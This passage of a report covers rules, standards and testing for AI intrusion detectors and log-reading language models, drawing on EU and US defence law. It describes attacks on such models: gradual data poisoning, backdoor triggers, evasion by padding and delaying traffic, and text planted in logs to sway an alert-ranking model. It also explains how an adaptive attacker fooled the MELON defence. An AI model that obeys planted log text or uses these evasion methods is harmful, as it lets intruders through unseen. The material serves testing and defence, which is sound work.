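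The 2026 amendment probably closes this route. A product no longer meets the condition if it needs a third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The amendment gives radio interference as an example and doesn't mention cybersecurity, but its wording seems broad enough to cover it.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready.

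A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The amendment does not settle whether retraining counts as such a change. A vendor could argue that a detector built to retrain every month keeps the same design no matter how much its learned baseline changes.

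The rules are also lenient on retraining once the duties apply. A system that continues to learn does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the initial assessment. This spares vendors a new assessment every month, but a boiling frog attack, which poisons the training data gradually, could stay within the planned changes.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

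The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted as Regulation 2024/2847, covers software and hardware products with or without AI. It lists some of them as "important" and divides these into two classes. A product's class depends on its core function and determines who must check the product.

| Category | Examples | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Network management systems, SIEM platforms, routers, switches | The vendor may do its own if it fully applies a recognised standard or certification scheme; otherwise a third party must do it |
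| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | A third party must do it, with an exception for some open-source software |
| Most other products | Software whose core function is on neither list | The vendor may do its own |

An approved body can examine the design of a class II product, after which the vendor ensures that every copy matches it. The vendor can instead have the body approve and monitor its whole quality system, or use a suitable European certification scheme if one exists.

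Because products are classified by core function, a vendor that sells its detector alone needs a third-party assessment. If it sells the same model as a minor feature of a network management system, it may be able to assess the product itself, even though the model would read the same traffic and face the same attackers.

Since 11 September 2026, vendors have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Vendors that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

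Those requirements oblige vendors to assess cybersecurity risks, protect data and programs against unauthorised changes, and release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They do not name data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection. The rule on unauthorised changes clearly covers an intruder who breaks into a training database, but it fits gradual poisoning less well, as does ordinary change control.

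The rule on known vulnerabilities is harder to apply to detection models. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If this includes every way of disguising traffic, vendors could lawfully sell hardly any detectors and might have to report every intruder who got past one. If it excludes all weaknesses in models, a vendor could sell a detector that it knew contained a backdoor. A sensible reading would treat a backdoor as a vulnerability and an ordinary miss as a performance limit. Many evasion attacks would fall between the two, and the vendor should at least cover them in its risk assessment.

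If a high-risk AI product is also subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's security requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The separate requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply, according to the European Commission's *Recital 77*. Under the recital, the risk assessment should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but only for high-risk systems. Most intrusion detectors are not high-risk, so this explicit instruction does not apply to them.

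### The standards behind the laws

Technical standards will largely determine what assessors test. European standards bodies are preparing them for the product categories in the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's requirements do not name attacks on models, so a standard for intrusion detection could meet them with tests of passwords, updates and access controls, much like the tests for the 5G analytics function. Buyers should therefore check whether the standard a vendor cites includes tests for altered traffic or poisoned training data.

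The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are working on prEN 18282, a draft standard for the AI Act that covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. Once the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The voluntary EN 304 223 does not carry this presumption.

Even a listed version of prEN 18282 would mainly help providers of high-risk systems. Vendors of ordinary intrusion detectors would have no legal duty to use it, though customers could ask for it in their contracts.

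### How US defence authorises AI

A DoD computer system needs an authorisation to operate, in which an official formally accepts the risk of running it. DoD (2025) explains how to apply this process to AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which reached its second version in July 2025. The guide creates no new mandates. Each part of DoD can choose which of the suggested controls suit its systems, but it must still get the authorisation.

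The computers and software that host a model need authorisation, but the model does not need its own. Their authorisation file must include a security assessment of the model, covering where it came from, how its developer trained it, and the results of security scans and tests. The main change in the second version was the addition of a list of controls to consider when assessing models.

Adding a model to an authorised system usually doesn't require a new authorisation unless it changes the risk. DoD lists continued training after deployment as a threat to AI and considers it essential to define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into operation. For a detector that retrains monthly, the limit on missed attacks suggested earlier could be one such condition. The guide gives no figure, and DoD acknowledges no single set of criteria would suit every model.

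Several of the other threats are familiar from intrusion detection, including evasion, data poisoning and "chaff", which is junk data that an attacker sends to influence a model's output. DoD also warns that attackers can send inputs that make monitoring consume more resources, so that the monitoring itself harms the defender. Flooding an alert queue would have this effect.

### Input validation on a flow record

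One of the suggested controls, SI-10, comes from a catalogue published by NIST and requires an organisation to check that inputs are valid. For a detector that reads flow records, this could mean checking that:

- the port is a whole number from 0 to 65,535;
- the duration is not negative;
- the number of packets multiplied by their mean size equals the total number of bytes.

The impossible flow from the earlier example would fail the last check, as would many inputs that gradient methods produce. Real packets cannot create such records, so a failure suggests a fault or someone tampering with records on their way to the detector. But an intruder who pads and delays real packets would pass all three checks.

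The operator also needs a rule for records that fail validation. If the detector silently discards them, an attacker who can corrupt a record can hide a connection. A related control, SI-10(3), requires predictable behaviour when input is invalid. For a detector, this could mean keeping the original record and raising an alert.

DoD lists SI-10 for models in use but not for models in development. A detector that retrains on live traffic is in both stages, because a record it reads today may be in its training data next month. The operator should repeat the SI-10 input checks before each retraining.

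An operator could help protect a language model that reads logs by withholding from it any user name that contains spaces or exceeds 30 characters, while keeping the original for human investigators. In the attack on SocialNet, the planted user name was a whole sentence about repairing a web server. This check would not work for fields that normally contain free text.

Another control on the list, "tainting" (SI-20), means planting marked data that shows whether someone has stolen information. NIST's name for it is misleading because programmers often use the word for tracking untrusted data through a program, which would be useful against prompt injection.

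### What Congress added

The National Defense Authorization Act is the yearly US defence policy law. Congress enacted the fiscal year 2026 version on 18 December 2025, and it includes two sections on the security of the Department of Defense's AI.

The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave DoD 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy that must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, model tampering, model copying and supply-chain attacks. The policy must also cover serialisation attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that it runs when a user loads the model. The section does not name evasion, but its list is not exhaustive. It also requires standards for testing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from corruption and manipulation.

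The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires DoD to create a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow the framework through DoD's purchasing rules. The framework must cover insider threats, theft, adversarial tampering and supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) attributes the data-poisoning provision to section 1512.) The framework applies to a model's training data, code and parameters as well as to the finished product.

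Congress wanted DoD to build the framework onto existing schemes as far as feasible, including Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC assesses how well contractors protect certain government information on their own systems. Extending it to AI could make vendors guard their training data and models more carefully, but it would not measure how many disguised attacks a vendor's detector misses. Congress created a separate team in section 1533 whose assessment framework comes closer to measuring this, because it must include performance standards and testing procedures for models.

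Two other instructions may soften the rules for intrusion detectors. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, so a small flow classifier will probably face lighter requirements than a large language model. DoD must also weigh the security benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that DoD only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. The law firm warns that CMMC took years to come into effect after Congress first provided for it in the defence law for fiscal year 2020. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, reports that DoD suspended CMMC's second phase in July, four months before it was due to start, to look for ways to reduce paperwork.

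Section 1512 also required DoD to review its AI security and report to two congressional committees by 31 August 2026. The report was still outstanding three weeks before the deadline, according to the same article. The law does not require DoD to publish the report or the policy due in June, so contractors may not learn what is in either document until it appears in purchasing rules.

### One detector, two buyers

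Suppose a firm sells the same AI intrusion detector to a European mobile operator and to the DoD. Its classifier reads flow records and retrains every month. Its language model ranks the alerts and answers analysts' questions but cannot disconnect anything.

| Duty on the firm | Buyer | When it applies | Does it concern the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | European | Since September 2026 | Only if the flaw is in the model, and it is unclear whether evasion counts |
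| Support staff training in AI; tell users they are dealing with AI (AI Act) | European | Now | No |
| Meet security requirements and pass a third-party assessment (Cyber Resilience Act) | European | 11 December 2027 | Indirectly, through the risk assessment |
| Resist poisoning and evasion (AI Act, Article 15) | European | 2 December 2027, but only if the detector is high-risk | Yes |
| Supply evidence for the system's authorisation | DoD | Now | Yes, but with no fixed pass mark |
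| Protect defence information on its own systems | DoD | Now, if the contract requires it | No |
| Follow the section 1513 framework | DoD | No date set | Yes, at least on poisoning and tampering |

Neither of the two EU Acts currently requires the firm to test its model against an attacker. The mobile operator has its own duties under NIS 2, a separate EU directive on network security, including managing risks from suppliers. It could use the contract to demand such tests before 2027.

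DoD's authorisation process already requires evidence about the model, but the authorising official decides how much is enough. Rules on protecting defence information, including CMMC, exempt contracts solely for unmodified off-the-shelf products. The firm would probably lose this exemption if it customised the detector or retrained it for DoD on defence traffic. Section 1513 has no such exemption, so its framework may cover vendors that CMMC does not.

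The language model could also prevent the sale, because Section 1532 of the same law prohibits DoD from acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, without a waiver. If the European version uses a DeepSeek model to rank alerts, the firm would need to replace that model for DoD and test the product again with the new one, because results for one language model may not hold for another.

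If the mobile operator asks for a feature that automatically disconnects phones that appear infected, and that feature can also block emergency calls, its failure could endanger people. The system would then probably count as high-risk in Europe and have to meet Article 15 from December 2027. The fixed rule for emergency calls described earlier would reduce the danger and strengthen the firm's case that the system is not high-risk.

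The firm could prepare much of the evidence once and use it for both buyers. A record of the detector's training data, a test on traffic with real delays and padding, and a comparison of each retrained version with an older one would support both DoD's authorisation and the European risk assessment. But none of these laws or guides sets a maximum miss rate. Both buyers could still deploy a detector that misses 60% of disguised attacks if the firm documents the weakness and the assessor and the DoD official accept the remaining risk.

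## Testing and certifying a monitoring model

The laws and standards described so far mostly leave vendors, buyers and assessors to design the tests. Some general advice exists, such as ETSI's TR 103 910 (February 2025), which describes test types and quality criteria for machine learning systems. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, includes it in its list *Certification and evaluation*.

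The detector in the last example combines a flow classifier that retrains monthly with a language model that ranks alerts. A full test of it could have seven steps, done in order because the later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

### A test in seven steps

The tester begins by writing down what the attacker wants and what the attacker can see and change. Each goal should be something that either happens or doesn't, such as uploading 40 megabytes from an office laptop to an outside server within one working day without raising an alert, or getting the payroll server isolated. The tester should plan one test with full access (white-box) and one with little access (black-box). A white-box test can overstate the danger, but a black-box test can pass a defence that works only while nobody knows about it. Comparing the results shows how much the defence depends on secrecy.

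Next, the tester fixes the false positive rate. Any operator can catch more attacks by lowering the threshold, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate. The tester might set the threshold to flag 0.1% of flows in one week of the buyer's harmless traffic, then check the rate on another week. Ten false alerts in 10,000 flows would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so a sample of a million flows would be better. This step shows whether analysts could cope with the alerts. The threshold then has to stay the same for the rest of the test, and false alerts from any extra filter count towards the total. Otherwise, a vendor could switch on an input check with a 10% false positive rate, like the one Olukola and Rahimi tested, and report only the attacks it stopped.

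In the third step, the tester measures the miss rate on undisguised attacks. The tester should record new attacks on the buyer's network if possible, since the Potsdam replication showed how badly a detector can do on new traffic. If the detector misses 50 of 1,000 attacks, the miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6.5%. The tester should report a separate rate for each kind of attack, because a single flood can produce thousands of flows, and a detector that catches all of them could still miss every quiet upload.

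The tester then disguises the same attacks and sends them across a test network as real packets. For each attempt, the tester records whether the detector raised an alert and whether the attack still worked, for instance whether the stolen files arrived intact. An attempt does not count as a miss if the disguise broke the attack. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 40% at the same threshold, the disguises are the likely cause, because nothing else has changed.

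To test retraining, the tester makes two copies of the detector and replays several months of recorded traffic to both, adding the attacker's traffic to only one. Both copies retrain on schedule. Ordinary changes in the network affect them equally, so if only the poisoned copy starts to miss the target intrusion, the poisoning is the cause. The test covers several retraining cycles because a boiling frog attack poisons the detector too gradually to show up in one. The tester can also check for backdoors by planting a trigger in one copy's training data and comparing how well that copy detects attacks with and without the trigger. These tests show how much poisoning the detector tolerates, but not whether its current training data is clean.

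To test the language model, the tester plants text wherever outsiders can write to the logs and gives the model each alert twice, with and without the text. The tester then reports the share of alerts whose outcome the text changes, for instance from escalated to closed. The planted texts should include false explanations as well as instructions, because the attack on AIOps agents succeeded with false explanations and failed with instructions. Ordinary software can count the closed alerts, so the test doesn't need a language model to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language models are unreliable judges of this because attackers can fool the judge too, and they checked their own results by hand.

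The last step is to test recovery. The tester tells the operator that someone started poisoning the detector on 3 March, and times the response. The operator has to find the last clean version, restore it, and run the flow records stored since 3 March through it to look for intrusions that the poisoned version missed. The restored version was trained on older traffic, so the tester also measures its false positive rate again. ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but only recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state, so a company could have a tested plan without a clean copy of the model.

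### Why fixed lists of attacks flatter a defence

Taking all the disguises and planted texts from a published list saves testers work and makes products easy to compare. But developers can train on the list, and a detector that recognises the listed disguises may fail against new ones.

Alatawi combined classification performance and resistance to evasion into a "Robustness Index", on which the defended ensemble scored 0.98. A buyer who saw only that score would not know that the ensemble had trained on the same eight attacks used to test it.

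Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations measured how much difference this can make, using 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported that attackers almost never succeeded. Developers usually test such defences with a fixed set of known attacks, or with an automatic attack not adapted to the defence.

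The new attacks were adaptive, which means that the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Each attack ran as a loop that proposed some texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers had four versions of this loop:

- a gradient method, related to FGSM and PGD;
- reinforcement learning, which trained a language model to write better attacks;
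- a search, in which a language model made variations on the most successful texts;
- an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
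| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers; MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100%; 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% for all three |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
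| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

MELON runs the model a second time and asks it only to summarise the material it has read. If the model still tries to take the same actions as in the first run, the material probably contains an injection. An attacker who knew this adapted by adding a sentence that told the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was summarising a file, so the second run showed no sign of the injection.

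On a subset of the tests, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while for every test at least one human participant succeeded. The comparison favours the humans because it combines many people's attempts and compares them with a single program. Still, it suggests that testing without human attackers will miss some weaknesses.

These success rates are probably higher than a typical intruder would achieve. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they targeted the separate detectors, their search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who plants text in a company's logs usually sees neither the score nor the verdict. The researchers also did not test monitoring assistants, but their results do show that a low success rate for known attacks is very weak evidence of security.

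The paper also found that training on a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way it had for image classifiers. According to the paper, adversarial training gives meaningful protection only if it searches for new worst-case changes to the input while the model learns, and even then only against the kind of change it searched for.

A standard can require adaptive testing by specifying the attacker's resources instead of listing attacks. It could, for instance, give two experienced testers ten working days, the full documentation and a copy of the detector to practise on. The testers would then report the best disguise they found and how long it took. Results would depend on the testers' skill, so products would be harder to compare. A short fixed list of attacks is still useful as a preliminary check, because a detector that fails against well-known attacks needs no further testing.

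### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose a tester sends 300 disguised attacks and the detector catches all of them. If each attack independently had a probability p of getting through, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the limit is about 1%. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower it to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. One success in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

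The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue of attack collections. The Ottawa study of malicious network requests, for example, used 20 attacks and nine variants of each. If all the variants of an attack succeed or fail together, 200 failed attempts provide only 20 independent results, and the upper limit is 14% rather than 1.5%.

The limit also applies only to the population of attacks the tester sampled. If every attack in the sample used padding, the result provides no limit on attacks that use delays. A real attacker also looks for the method most likely to work rather than choosing at random. Adaptive tests come closer to this, but the formula doesn't apply to them because each attempt builds on the last. A tester should therefore report the success rate for a random sample of known attacks separately from the best result of a determined attempt to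 break the detector. Nasr and colleagues point out that even the second kind of test can never prove that a defence is robust, only that the test failed to break it.

### Certificates for every change within a distance

A robustness certificate covers every change to the input up to a stated size, including changes that no tester has thought of. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) states that exact methods of calculating a certificate have not scaled to models with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing can be used with large models because it needs only their outputs.

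The method takes the scaled features of a flow and adds random noise to them, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It asks the model to classify the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the class with the most votes. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no change to the features smaller than

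R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The formula is easiest to understand if the boundary between "attack" and "harmless" is flat. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original flow. If the flow is at distance d from the boundary, a share Φ(d/σ) of the cloud falls on the correct side. When that share is 95%, the flow must be 1.645 standard deviations from the boundary. With σ = 0.25, this gives

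R = 0.25 × 1.645 ≈ 0.41.

Moving the flow by less than 0.41 leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side, so the vote stays the same. Cohen's team showed that no other boundary shape gives a smaller distance.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the features, so an attacker could change one feature by 0.41 or 14 features by 0.11 each.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from the votes. Li used 200 noisy copies of each flow and required 99.9% confidence. At least 199 of the 200 must agree for the lower limit to reach 95%. Even if all 200 agree, the limit is only 96.6%, and the radius cannot exceed 0.46. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius could reach 0.80, but each vote requires another run of the language model. Li also used 20 runs to pick the leading class, which makes 220 runs per flow. On the network with ten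 million daily flows, certifying everything would take 2.2 billion runs a day. A company could more realistically certify a sample of flows before it deploys a new version.

Smoothing also works badly on a model trained without noise. Li measured certified accuracy, the share of flows that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certificate. Language models trained only on ordinary traffic scored between 14% and 57%. Adding noisy copies to the training data raised certified accuracy to between 68% and 100% on two datasets. On a third, it stayed at 24% or less until Li added more noisy copies, after which it reached 69% for one model and 76% for another.

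If the lower limit on p is not above one half, the method abstains. In Li's tests, adding noise to every feature led to abstention rates of up to 68%. On one dataset, the rate fell from 68% to 8% when noise was added only to features that an attacker directly controls. The improvement came mostly from using the same kind of noise in training and certification, since a random choice of features did about as well. An operator still has to decide what happens when the model abstains. Treating the flow as suspicious adds false alerts, but if the flow is allowed through, intruders can try to evade detection by making the model abstain.

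### Why the radius does not limit what an attacker can send

A single radius suits images better than traffic, because all pixels measure the same thing, while flow features include counts, durations and flags. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, adapted smoothing to this. Their method learns a weight wᵢ for each feature and multiplies the noise by it, so features that can vary a lot without changing the verdict receive more noise. The radius for feature i becomes

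rᵢ = wᵢ × Φ⁻¹(p).

When p is 95%, a weight of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.82, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.16. If an attacker changes one feature by its full radius, the guarantee no longer covers any change to the others. Wang and colleagues applied the method to three traffic analysis systems, including Kitsune, and obtained larger guaranteed regions than earlier methods did.

The certification of Kitsune covered only traffic that the detector had accepted as normal. Flagged traffic was considered too far from the decision boundary to need a certificate. That may be true of crude attacks, but an intruder who blends in with normal traffic deliberately stays close to the boundary. A certificate for accepted traffic can show that small variations will not cause false alarms, but it does not guarantee that a detected attack will still be detected after small changes.

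All these radii are distances in feature space, where small changes to real traffic can be large. Suppose the intruder spreads the seven-minute invoice upload over an eight-hour day, which adds 473 minutes to its duration. If the detector divides durations by a standard deviation of ten minutes, the change is about 47 units, more than 100 times the radius of 0.41. Splitting the upload into 50 connections also avoids the certificate, because each connection is a new flow with its own features.

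Another problem is TCP flags, single bits in a packet that mark, for example, the start or end of a connection. Li scales them to 0 or 1 and argues that the certificate is cautious because a change of 0.15 cannot flip a flag. But an attacker who sets a flag changes that feature by a full unit, which is beyond the radius. Li's certificate also assumes that features outside the attacker's direct control stay fixed. In one of the datasets, these include the average gap between packets in the whole flow, which changes when an attacker delays packets.

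The certified region also contains many flows that cannot exist, such as ten packets averaging 530 bytes but totalling 10,000 bytes. A large radius can therefore still exclude most of what an intruder would do.

A better approach is to certify the model against changes to the traffic itself. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers combinations of padding, delays and extra packets. Its method creates noisy copies that reflect these three kinds of change, rather than adding noise only to a list of features. The paper reports tests on six models and two datasets, with much stronger guarantees against such attacks than earlier methods gave. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related mathematical problem of giving one guarantee for inputs that mix continuous and discrete values. It was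 designed for multimodal models, but flow records have the same mixture.

Even a certificate for real packets guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, not that it is correct, so a backdoored model could have a certificate for its wrong answer. The certificate also applies only to one set of model parameters, so it expires when the detector is retrained.

### What an official certificate attests

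Certification by an outside body differs from a mathematical certificate, though buyers could easily confuse the two. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people among the things an assessment can cover. For a monitoring model, four possibilities matter most.

| What the certificate covers | Who might assess it | What they would check | What they could miss |
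|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's process | A certification body, for example under ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities and records | A well-run company's detector may still miss most disguised attacks |
| The product | A licensed laboratory or an approved body | Access controls, updates and other stated security functions | Weaknesses in the model, unless the requirements mention them |
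| One model version | An independent tester or the buyer | The seven steps above | Anything that changes at the next retraining |
| Continued operation | The operator or an outside auditor, with automated tools | Regular measurements against set limits | Attacks that the automated tests do not include |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor can check whether somebody is responsible for a model's risks and whether the company follows its own procedures, but does not attack the model. Common Criteria is the best-known security scheme for products. Laboratories evaluate a specific version against a list of security functions. The list does not have to include resistance to poisoning or evasion, so a buyer needs to read it as well as the certificate.

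A claim to conform to EN 304 223 is mostly about the developer's and operator's processes, because the standard sets no pass mark for a model. A separate document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking conformity. EN 304 223 doesn't specify who should do the checks, so a claim may rest only on the vendor's own checks.

One rule in the standard would help with certificates for a single model version. It requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If a test report includes the hash, the buyer can check that the tested model is the one in use. Retraining changes the hash, so a detector that retrains every month will match its test report for a month at most.

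ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes a way to certify that a system still meets its requirements while it operates. In a traditional audit, people collect evidence during a set period and write a report. Under ETSI's method, the organisation turns each requirement into a measurement with a limit. Software then collects the measurements continuously, compares them with the limits and updates the system's conformity status, which the assessor can withdraw. The organisation can carry out the assessment itself, hire an outside assessor or seek a certificate.

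For the intrusion detector, the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks might mean missing no more than 15% of a set of disguised attacks, measured after each retraining. ETSI does not supply such limits. Its two worked examples concern leaks of personal data from a support assistant and changing data in a sales forecasting system.

An intrusion detector is also harder to audit this way than a sales forecasting system, whose forecasts can eventually be compared with actual sales. The detector's operating records include the alerts it raised but not the intrusions it missed, so the operator can't calculate its miss rate from them. The operator would have to send known attacks through the system regularly and mark them to keep them out of the next round of training. These automated tests also use a fixed list of attacks, so they have the weakness described above. They can show that a detector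 has become worse, but human attackers would still need to test it occasionally to find new ways past it.

### When to test again

A full test after every retraining would be too expensive for most companies, and a detector that updates after every event would never finish testing. A practical compromise is to run a short automatic test on each new version and save the full test for larger changes.

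The short test can replay the same 1,000 recorded attacks to the new version and to an older one, so that the tester can look at the cases where the two disagree. Suppose the old version misses 50 attacks and the new one misses 70, with the new version missing 25 that the old one caught and catching five that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 3 in 10,000. If the tester had used different attacks for each version, a gap of 20 misses could easily be chance.

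Without such a calculation, the rule suggested earlier, which rejects any version that misses more attacks than the one from six months before, is too strict. It would reject almost half of all versions that are as good as the earlier one. Allowing a small margin solves this, but each new version has to be compared with a fixed version that passed the full test. If the company instead compares each version with the previous month's and allows a rise of one percentage point, the miss rate could grow by 12 points in a year.

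The same approach gives a definition of a "major" update, which EN 304 223 lacks. The company could store a sample of 100,000 flows and count how many of the model's verdicts on them have changed since the last full test. If more than 500 changes trigger a full test and each retraining changes another 100 verdicts, the sixth retraining triggers one, even though none of the six looked major. This count would probably miss a backdoor, so the company still needs other triggers for a full test.

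A monitoring model should be tested again when the system around it changes. ETSI requires a new threat review whenever someone adds or changes a setting, which would include the alert threshold. New features, a new source of training data or a new log field that outsiders can write to should lead to a full test of the parts they affect, as should a newly published attack or a real intrusion that the detector missed. If none of these happens, a yearly test would at least account for what attackers have learned since the last one.

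The language model needs its own triggers for retesting. A change to its standing instructions or tools can affect how it responds to planted text, even if the model stays the same. ETSI recommends an audit log of changes to these instructions, which would show when a new test is due. Many companies use a language model that runs on its developer's servers, and the developer may replace it with a newer version. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and numbered versions so that operators can evaluate a change before it reaches them. Without a numbered version, an operator cannot tell whether earlier test results still apply to the model in use.

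## Does the absence of requirements hold back adoption?

A full test of a monitoring model takes skilled people and weeks of work, and no standard or law yet defines a pass. Some people in the industry suggest that gaps like this make organisations slower to adopt AI in their networks, or to let it do more than advise. If they are right, a good security requirement would speed up adoption as well as make models safer. The opposing view is that security approval already takes too long, and that operators hold back for other reasons.

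### How missing requirements could deter a buyer

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an AI intrusion detector. Two vendors each report 99% accuracy, but they tested on different traffic and attacks, so the group cannot tell which product would miss fewer intruders. If there were an agreed minimum standard, the security chief who has to approve the purchase could check both products against it. Without one, she has to rely on her own judgement and defend it if the detector fails. Refusing is safer for her, because nobody will blame her for an intrusion that a rejected product might have caught.

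The vendor has a similar problem. If an intruder gets past its detector, a vendor that had met a recognised standard could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. A vendor with only its own test results has weaker evidence, so it may advise customers not to let the detector act by itself.

Buyers also repeat each other's work. Suppose 50 buyers each spend 30 days reviewing the same detector, and 20 of those days go on questions with the same answer for everyone, such as how the vendor protects its training data. Together they spend 1,500 days. If one trusted body answered the common questions once, the total would fall to 20 + 50 × 10 = 520 days. Each buyer would still need the other ten days to check miss rates and false positive rates, which depend on its own traffic.

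### Who makes the argument

Several sources make parts of the argument that a lack of requirements holds back adoption. The trade site SecurityBrief Asia, reporting on research by the consulting firm EY, calls the gap in AI assurance a key risk for "future technology adoption". The research found that telecom companies lag behind other industries in using internal audits, AI ethics policies and third-party attestations. EY (2025) links the gap to customer acceptance of AI, which it does not take for granted.

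Guy Lupo of TM Forum, a telecom industry association, is more emphatic. "Autonomy without proven assurance is a leap of faith the industry cannot afford," he says in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of operators believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence. Lupo has an interest in the argument, because TM Forum announced an AI governance certification in October 2026, with ten telecom companies as founding members. The survey figures also partly undermine his argument. Most operators seem to trust their AI without evidence, so the lack of it may not be putting them off.

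Darktrace, which sells AI for detecting intrusions, says in *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* that security buyers hesitate to let AI act autonomously, and that vendors who reveal little about their products can make them more hesitant.

In an October 2026 Reuters interview carried by the broadcaster CNA, AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, questioned whether open-source developers followed comparable security standards. He also said that outside software and AI agents created problems that AT&T could not solve alone. He did not say that AT&T was delaying any purchase because of these risks.

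These statements concern evidence, transparency and common practice. None of them describes a case in which an operator rejected a monitoring model because no security requirement covered it.

### When the approval process is the barrier

Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, describes the process of getting an authorisation to operate as a major barrier between commercial technology and the military. She is a US Space Force major and a former fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

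NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 security controls, and several hundred apply to most military systems. Each authorising official is supposed to adapt the list, but few publish the controls they consider most important. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, with different forms and expectations. A new vendor may spend months finding one with the authority and time to review its product. A cybersecurity firm examined 20 projects and found that authorisation took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for access to government portals. Unclear or inaccessible expectations contributed to the delay in projects that took over a year.

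This evidence is suggestive but limited. Carroll found no baseline data on approval times, so she relied on documents and practitioners' accounts. She also followed a hypothetical AI drone project through the process. Most of the delays she describes affect any new software, so they are weak evidence about monitoring models in particular. The 20 projects came from a single firm.

Her account also supports part of the argument for requirements. In the drone example, the vendor and the official have no standard "minimum or critical controls" to refer to, so they are left in a "subjective negotiation" over what is enough. She also cites a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor. Three of the five weapons programmes it examined had signed contracts without cybersecurity process requirements. Contractors told the auditors that phrases such as "comply with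 the RMF", the government's risk management framework, did not make clear what the government wanted.
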